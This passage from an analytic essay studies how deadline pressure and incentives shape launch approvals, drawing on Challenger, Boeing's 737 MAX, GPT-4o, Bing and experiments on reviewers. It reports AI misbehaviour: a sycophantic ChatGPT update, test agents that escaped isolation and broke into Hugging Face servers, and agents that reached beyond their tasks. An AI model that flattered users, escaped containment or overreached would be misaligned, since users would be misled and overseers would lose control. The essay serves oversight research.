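The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position and recommended launching Challenger at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had planned 15 shuttle flights for 1986, up from nine the year before, and was considering a second supplier of boosters. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that Thiokol had to show the launch was unsafe, although contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe.

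The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She reviewed the records of earlier launches and concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Hot gas had first damaged an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. By 1986, anyone who argued that the seals were too dangerous to fly had to contradict years of paperwork, some of it written by the engineers who were now objecting.

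Vaughan's account better explains why the shuttle was still flying with that joint, and why people who weren't reckless approved its flights. It is less able to explain why the recommendation changed during the half-hour break, when the managers learned nothing new about O-rings. Vaughan doesn't deny that schedules mattered, but thinks they had shaped everyone's idea of normal long before that night.

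The two explanations call for different safeguards. A reviewer with a protected veto helps against pressure from a customer or a boss, but not if the reviewer also thinks the risk is normal. Suppose the retailer accepts $3,000 a month in wrongful refunds from its agent, and the figure then rises by a tenth every month. No single increase looks alarming, but after a year the loss is above $9,400 a month. To catch this, someone has to compare each month's loss with the original $3,000 instead of the previous month's figure.

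Nobody faced criminal charges over the launch. Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee. One of the first people whose career suffered was McDonald, who had refused to sign off on the launch. Thiokol took away much of his job after he testified, but relented when members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the joint.

### Boeing employees who approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new design. US law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees with the FAA's authorisation approve designs on the agency's behalf, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

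This arrangement came under scrutiny after two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, readings from a faulty sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. Managers kept a countdown clock in a meeting room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots, so it had a financial reason to play down MCAS.

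In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that at least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency, though no rule clearly required them to.

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, and the survey can't show that pressure changed any particular approval. But Boeing ran it almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers as it can influence testimony after an accident.

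Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft who interferes with these employees' work for the FAA now breaks the law and can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning the employees other duties that conflict with that work. This is unusual because laws on sign-off mostly hold someone responsible for a bad approval, not for pressuring the approver.

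The pressure has continued. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the work to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for several violations. Among other things, it alleged that one of the authorised employees had found that a 737 MAX didn't meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had pressed them to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

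Very few people have answered personally for the MAX. Boeing removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he later paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors after the crashes. Prosecutors charged a former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. None of the employees who had approved the design on the FAA's behalf faced charges. Boeing itself agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

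### One week to test GPT-4o

Employees of AI developers also test and approve their own employer's product, but usually without a regulator overseeing them. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. The release was the company's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, under which an advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide.

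According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May and testers squeezed their work into a single week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

The Safety Advisory Group got its evidence, though the testers had warned that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* rates the model low in three of the four categories of severe risk and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, and that the team had agreed afterwards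 not to do it that way again.

The team had at least prepared for the rush by rehearsing the tests in the weeks before and booking human evaluators in several cities. In April its representative also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This meant an approver could reject the newer version without cancelling the event, but it would have helped only if the testers found the problem within the week.

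As far as anyone knows, no catastrophic ability went undetected because of the hurry, and employees had expected the model to pass. The low ratings may well have been correct, but a group with little time to read the results could easily miss a wrong rating. Jan Leike, who had co-led another safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. The following April, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, which OpenAI disputed.

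### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer and unusually frank account of the decision to launch, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

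The automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. But some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It approved the launch based on the good test results despite the testers' vague unease, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

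OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday the company began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, so this may not be a case of schedule pressure. As with Challenger, experts with a worry they couldn't quantify were overruled by people who had data. The data was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on those tests.

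Before this update, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured deception and hallucination (making things up), but mainly to track progress. It has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over deception, reliability or personality even if the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to the launch process.

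These sensible changes give testers' concerns some formal weight. But OpenAI's account refers to the decision-maker only as "we", and the new rule doesn't say who decides whether a concern is serious enough to stop a launch. If that person also wants to launch, a tester who thinks a model feels slightly off may again have little influence.

### Bing in India

According to Microsoft, it set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021, to review the most advanced models before their first release, and the board reviewed GPT-4. But in late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on users in India without the board's approval. The testers in April 2025 could at least state their doubts before the launch, whereas Microsoft seems to have started the India test without asking the reviewers.

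The main source is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026. According to a summary by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the advice may have come from staff below the leadership.

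A warning sign appeared in public on 23 November 2022, when a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies, but they resembled those that made headlines in February 2023, after Microsoft had opened the new Bing to a larger group. Semafor quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as saying that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the potential harms before the release. If so, their study should probably have included reading the support forum.

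OpenAI's board learned about the test by accident. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of what happened. After a board meeting, an employee took a director, Tasha McCauley, aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

The facts about Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing took years to come out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of the model in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam. Nobody at either company appears to have faced consequences, and it isn't publicly known why Microsoft didn't wait.

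A safety board can refuse a launch only if someone submits it for approval. Microsoft and OpenAI could have used a technical control to stop Bing's engineers from connecting the model to real users without the board's approval. The retailer's payment system could likewise block unregistered agents.

#### Whether a review was needed at all

Similar disputes came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had said another model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a deployment safety review. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's allegation that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model.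 Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman. The verdict was on Musk's claims, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

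David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board couldn't accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was responding to facts the lawyers had asked him to assume (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but his principle is still a good one, and close to Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule of judging the decision instead of the outcome. It also explains why Toner's request was useful. OpenAI's directors have the formal power to reverse a launch, but first they have to find out that a review is missing.

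### Letting a test continue

People can also approve something by deciding not to stop it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had shown earlier signs of trouble. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May one of OpenAI's teams spotted models under test using a software flaw to get onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced it to agents moving through the network using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

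The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into systems belonging to other companies' customers. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Whoever was on call should not take all the blame, because other people had set up the test and had not fixed it properly after the late-May discovery. In August a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The on-call staff may have assumed that someone had checked. If they had no written rule for when to stop a test, they were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had to argue for a temperature limit on the night they needed it.

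California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The suit is against the company and asks for civil penalties and changes to its business practices. No court has yet decided whether schedule pressure influenced the decision of 27 June.

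The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework requires at the High level for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework. A developer under launch pressure has an incentive to choose the more convenient reading of an unclear rule, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's reading is wrong. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the rule before the model was ready to release.

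### Launches that someone held back

Approvers sometimes refuse, though refusals get less attention than disasters. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features in May 2024 to continue its safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* describes a delay to the voice feature for further tests. Postponing one feature is a fairly easy way to refuse, since the company can still launch the product.

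In June 2026 OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 after the White House demanded safety checks. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that during the preview the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). For those weeks the government could stop him from giving a customer the model, which none of the company's own reviewers has the power to do.

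Business Today published its story on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The government was checking who could use a finished model, but the more urgent danger was in a test that involved no customers.

It is hard to say whether either delay prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If the extra checks on the voice feature had found nothing, employees might have called the delay a waste, and they could have been right.

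### The approvals that nobody investigates

In their teleconference, Thiokol and NASA discussed only the flights with damaged O-rings, and case histories can be selective in the same way. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, the pattern was clear. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

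Most of the cases above are famous because something went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how dangerous schedule pressure is. Suppose companies approve 1,000 launches, 800 of them under pressure, and 1% end badly whether or not there was pressure. Ten launches then end badly, eight of which were approved under pressure. Anyone who studied only those ten would find pressure in 80% of the failures and might well blame it, although in this example it made no difference. Pressure could still be harmful in reality, but finding out requires comparing these cases with launches that went well, or running an experiment.

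The shuttle had flown 24 times without a catastrophe before Challenger's last launch, often under schedule pressure. Rushing GPT-4o's testing into a week also seems to have done no catastrophic harm, and the public learned of it only because employees complained to a newspaper. There must be many similar approvals that nobody has complained about. Some harmful approvals are probably missing from the record too, because the harm was small or nobody traced it back to the decision.

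Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The value of the testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off depends on how often they said such things. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. If testers had said much the same about all of them, the remark was nearly useless as a warning, but ignoring it was a serious mistake if they had said it only about this one. OpenAI could learn how much weight to give such remarks by recording testers' doubts about every release, including those that turn out fine, and counting how often the doubts were justified.

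## Theory and experiments: what incentives and accountability do to reviewers

Experimenters can compare reviewers who differ in only one respect, such as who pays them or how much time they have. Few experimenters have studied people who approve AI agents. Many more have studied auditors, patent examiners, pilots and students. A simple theoretical model helps to show which part of an approver's job each study tests.

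### What it takes to make a reviewer say no

Imagine a reviewer who can block a launch alone and thinks only about their own interests. Real reviewers also have consciences and professional pride, so this is an illustration, with made-up numbers. The reviewer blocks only if

p · a · s > g

- p is the chance that the launch causes serious harm.
- a is the chance that, if it does, someone traces the harm to this reviewer.
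- s is the sanction the reviewer would then suffer, in dollars.
- g is what the reviewer gains personally by approving, plus the personal cost of blocking, such as a furious boss.

By contrast, if the launch is worth V and the harm would cost H, the company should block the launch when p × H exceeds V, so the threshold for p is V/H. For a launch worth $2 million and a possible harm of $40 million, that threshold is 5%.

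Now the company gives the reviewer a bonus for launching on time, so g is $30,000. The company keeps poor records, so a is only 0.2, and a reviewer who takes the blame loses $100,000 in future pay. Even if harm is certain, approving has an expected loss of only $20,000, less than the bonus, so the reviewer never blocks anything. If the company cuts g to $5,000 and improves its records until a is 0.9, the reviewer blocks when p exceeds 5,000/90,000, or about 5.6%, which is close to the company's own threshold.

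| | g | a | s | Reviewer blocks when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bonus, poor records | $30,000 | 0.2 | $100,000 | Never blocks |
| Small gain, good records | $5,000 | 0.9 | $100,000 | 5.6% |
| The same, with three signers | $5,000 | 0.3 | $100,000 | 16.7% |
| One signer, ten times the sanction | $5,000 | 0.9 | $1,000,000 | 0.6% |

In the third row, the company adds two more signers and will blame only one of the three if something goes wrong. Any of them could block a launch alone, but none will block one with a 10% chance of disaster, although the expected harm of $4 million is twice what the launch is worth. If the company would sanction all three in full, a stays at 0.9 and the problem disappears.

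The last row shows the opposite mistake. To protect their career, a reviewer who could lose $1 million blocks a launch with a 1% chance of disaster. The expected harm is $400,000, so the company gives up an expected $1.6 million by not launching.

If the company changed only the penalty, it would need a sanction of g × H / (a × V), or $3 million, to bring the first reviewer's threshold into line with its own. Hardly any employee could pay that, so in practice the company has to reduce the bonus or keep better records.

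The model assumes that H includes harm to outsiders. If customers would bear $30 million of the $40 million, the company's own interest is to launch at any risk below 20%, and a reviewer perfectly loyal to the company will approve launches that do more harm than good. The model also assumes that the reviewer knows p, but many of the experiments suggest that reviewers get p wrong.

### Auditors paid by the polluter

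The best evidence on changing reviewers' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

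1. The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was often too little to pay for taking the readings at all.
3. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
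4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

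Random assignment and central pay reduce g, because a plant can't drop a strict auditor. Repeating the readings raises a. The old system already had a large s, since an auditor who cheated could lose their certification. This achieved very little because the regulator barely looked at the reports, so a was close to zero.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy pay helped by itself. They also expect the reforms to depend on each other. For example, a plant could get around the higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the readings.

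This is harder to copy for AI agents because nobody can check whether a launch had a 5% chance of disaster the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney ten days later. A company can still repeat the tests behind the estimate. The retailer could pay an outside tester to rerun a random one in five of the refund agent's tests, without telling the original testers which ones. It could also stop the head of customer service from choosing the reviewers. OpenAI's leaders choose their own advisory group, which is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones.

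### Sincere bias

Some of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their reports were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied a kind of bias that is harder to fix. Participants were affiliated with an interested party, and the study compared what they said publicly with what they judged privately. Their private judgements leaned the same way, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said publicly.

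An earlier article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), gives an idea of how large the effect can be. They asked 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm to judge five ambiguous pieces of a company's accounting. Half imagined that the company itself had hired them, and the others imagined that a company doing business with it had hired them. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, even though the client was imaginary and couldn't have fired anyone.

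*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this moral seduction. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the organisations auditors examine also hire, pay and sometimes fire them. The accountants' code of ethics already tells them to be objective, but a rule against dishonesty does little about a bias they don't notice.

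In the model, this bias changes p. If loyalty to the product team makes a real risk of 8% look like 4%, the reviewer who blocks above 5.6% will approve the launch in good faith. A harsher sanction might stop this launch, but it would also make the reviewer block safe launches whose risk they judge correctly. Getting the estimate from someone with no ties to the product team, before that person hears what the team wants, makes more sense. The colleague who writes the dissent report under OpenAI's training guidelines has to estimate the risk independently, but still works for OpenAI.

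### Fewer hours for each case

A reviewer with good incentives still needs time to find problems. The US patent office provides unusually good data on this because it sets a time allowance for each application and shortens that allowance when it promotes an examiner. Each step up the pay scale cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top get about half as much time as those at the bottom.

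Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than examiners at grade 7. If a grade 7 examiner grants 50 of 100 applications, a grade 14 examiner grants about 65.

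Patent examiners who run out of time tend to grant the patent because of the burden of proof. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to find a reason to reject it. Frakes and Wasserman report that an examiner has an average of 19 hours for the entire examination. An examiner who hasn't found an earlier invention that would justify rejection by then normally has to grant the patent, even if a few more hours of searching would have found one. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers also had to show why it shouldn't go ahead. A company can reverse this burden by treating an AI agent as "not yet approved" whenever the reviewer runs out of time.

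The patent office didn't promote examiners at random, and senior examiners may also be better at helping applicants fix weak applications. Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with their own earlier record, which rules out differences in temperament between examiners but not everything that changes with seniority. IPWatchdog also reports their estimate that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This is a rough guess, because the office has never made a change nearly that large. A higher grant rate also doesn't prove that the extra patents are bad. The researchers infer this by assuming that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly.

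#### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return reviews new drugs to deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that in 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for a standard review to 10 months and kept it at 6 months for priority drugs. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues examined the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 to see whether the deadlines had affected safety.

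A study published in March 2008 found that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had a safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning. The figure for other drugs was 3%. The FDA disagreed, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" of the serious warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. The link remained in the revised analysis, but the rate for the 226 other drugs rose from 3% to 5%. Five per cent of 226 is only about 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings can change the result a lot.

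Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, revisited the question with more detailed data and found that decisions pile up just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems once on the market. They suggest that a deadline cuts short the discussion at the end of a review. Alternatively, drugs with worrying data may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The FDA didn't assign deadlines at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

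The two bodies of evidence still agree, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is too few hours, a company should give reviewers fewer launches. If the problem is a fixed date, extra staff won't help much when a warning arrives two days before launch. The reviewer needs permission to move the date, or at least something else to launch, like the older version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept in reserve.

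### Answering for the method or for the result

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that making people explain their decisions helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

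The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He added that people must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Many approvers of AI agents don't meet these conditions. They know the chief executive wants the launch, and people who know their audience's view tend to adopt it because that saves effort. The person who approved the refund agent in September also has to decide in December whether it may issue store credit, and refusing might look like admitting that the first approval was a mistake. The retailer could give the December decision to someone else. It could also tell approvers before they decide that they may have to explain their decision to a panel whose views they can't guess.

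*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which Tetlock and Mellers wrote for American intelligence agencies, lists both helpful and harmful effects of accountability. In some experiments, people who had to answer for their judgements estimated probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, they became defensive, put more money into failing projects, or let irrelevant details distract them.

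#### Judging the decision or the outcome

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviews to judge an approver's decision instead of its outcome. Psychologists call this process accountability, as distinct from outcome accountability, where people answer for results however they reached them.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability usually works better than outcome accountability in the laboratory. People search for information more thoroughly and are less likely to keep putting money into a failing project. One possible reason is that people feel safe as long as they can defend their method, while those who must get the right answer become anxious and rigid. But in one set of experiments, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks and better at tasks that required them to judge many features as a whole.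 Approving a launch seems closer to the second kind of task.

Patil and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that these results apply to real organisations. Participants in the process groups typically didn't know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to think carefully about how to defend their own. A company normally has a checklist, which employees can follow without much thought. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the groups differently. People in the process groups usually had an interview about how they had decided, which suggests respect for their opinion, while many in the outcome groups were just offered a bonus for being right. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could come from that show of respect.

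In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters who had to answer for accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This differs from the results of most laboratory studies. Those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. The tournament had up to 137 questions, so forecasters had many chances to learn from their mistakes, while an executive who approves four launches a year has very few.

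Outcomes are also hard to judge fairly when an approver has made only a few approvals. An approver who correctly estimates a 5% risk for each of 20 launches should expect about one to fail, and firing them for it would be wrong. If six fail, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because with a true risk of 5% that happens only about once in 3,000 sets of 20 launches. A company should therefore record each approver's estimates and review the whole record after a few years.

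People also game outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of H. J. Heinz, where division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. An approver whose bonus depends on a low number of incidents could similarly classify a serious incident as minor. Tetlock and Mellers also describe a mixed system at banks, where traders earn more for good results but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" by breaking risk limits. An approver could likewise get credit for a successful launch only if the agent had passed the agreed tests.

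### Adding a second checker

Many companies respond to a bad approval by asking for another signature. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a direct test of whether two people check a computer better than one.

The psychologist Linda Skitka first gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they steered, watched gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that signalled when to act, and they knew that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events. Students without it overlooked 0.18 of those six on average, and students with it overlooked 2.44. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Warning students about the aid's faults did not prevent this automation bias. Students with the aid still did better overall,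 responding correctly to 89% of all events, compared with 84% for the others.

In the second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction or telling students that they must check every instruction. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they overlooked as many events as everyone else.

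One reason may be that each person relies on the other. Skitka mentions an older experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. But in Skitka's own experiment, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do. It therefore tested a busy colleague, which is probably what most companies would get if they asked a senior engineer to countersign. A second reviewer with protected time and different information might do much better.

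Skitka also worked with Kathleen Mosier, a specialist in pilots' use of automation, on whether accountability reduces these errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that students made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional airline pilots, and the accountability they imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But these pilots weren't randomly assigned to feel accountable, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who say they do.

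In a more recent experiment with an AI-based dashboard that supports managers' decisions, telling people about the system's errors made them check its output more intensively, but telling them about their own responsibility didn't. Along with Skitka's training result, this suggests that ten examples of the refund agent's mistakes would help an approver more than a paragraph on the form about personal responsibility.

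### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed the honesty statement at the top, before giving any information. The best-known of their three experiments used 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although a higher figure could raise their premium. This looked like a very easy way to make people more honest, and government agencies began to copy it.

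Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included all five original researchers, found no effect in five new variations with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

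A company therefore has no good reason to expect better decisions from moving the signature line on its approval form. The failed replications concern only where people sign, so they don't show that a signature is useless. A signature can still raise *a* because it identifies who approved the launch. Nobody appears to have tested whether signing makes an executive read the test results more carefully.

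### People who approve what an AI does

The experiments on AI output are newer and fit the older results quite well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. An AI had extracted values from the tables, and participants had to accept each value or flag it as wrong. They corrected fewer errors when flagging one meant extra work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

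The extra work is a small version of g. Many approval processes have the same flaw, because approving takes one click while refusing means writing an explanation, attending a meeting and defending the refusal to the product team. The retailer could ask for the same half-page of reasons for either decision.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on agents that try to do more than their task requires. In one group, 34 people approved or rejected the agents' actions one at a time. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%, although they could have blocked each one by clicking no.

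Another group wrote permission rules for the agent in advance, and the agent asked them only about actions that the rules left open. In the first round of the experiment, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided case by case, though it had only 16 people. Cuneo and colleagues' envelope may have the same weakness, because it also depends on someone writing good limits in advance. A company would presumably give the job to people with more time and expertise than these participants, but it should still test the limits before relying on them.

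Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the ordinary display, a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. An interface that had the same effect on a deployment approver could make things worse, because the approver would be more confident but no more likely to be right.

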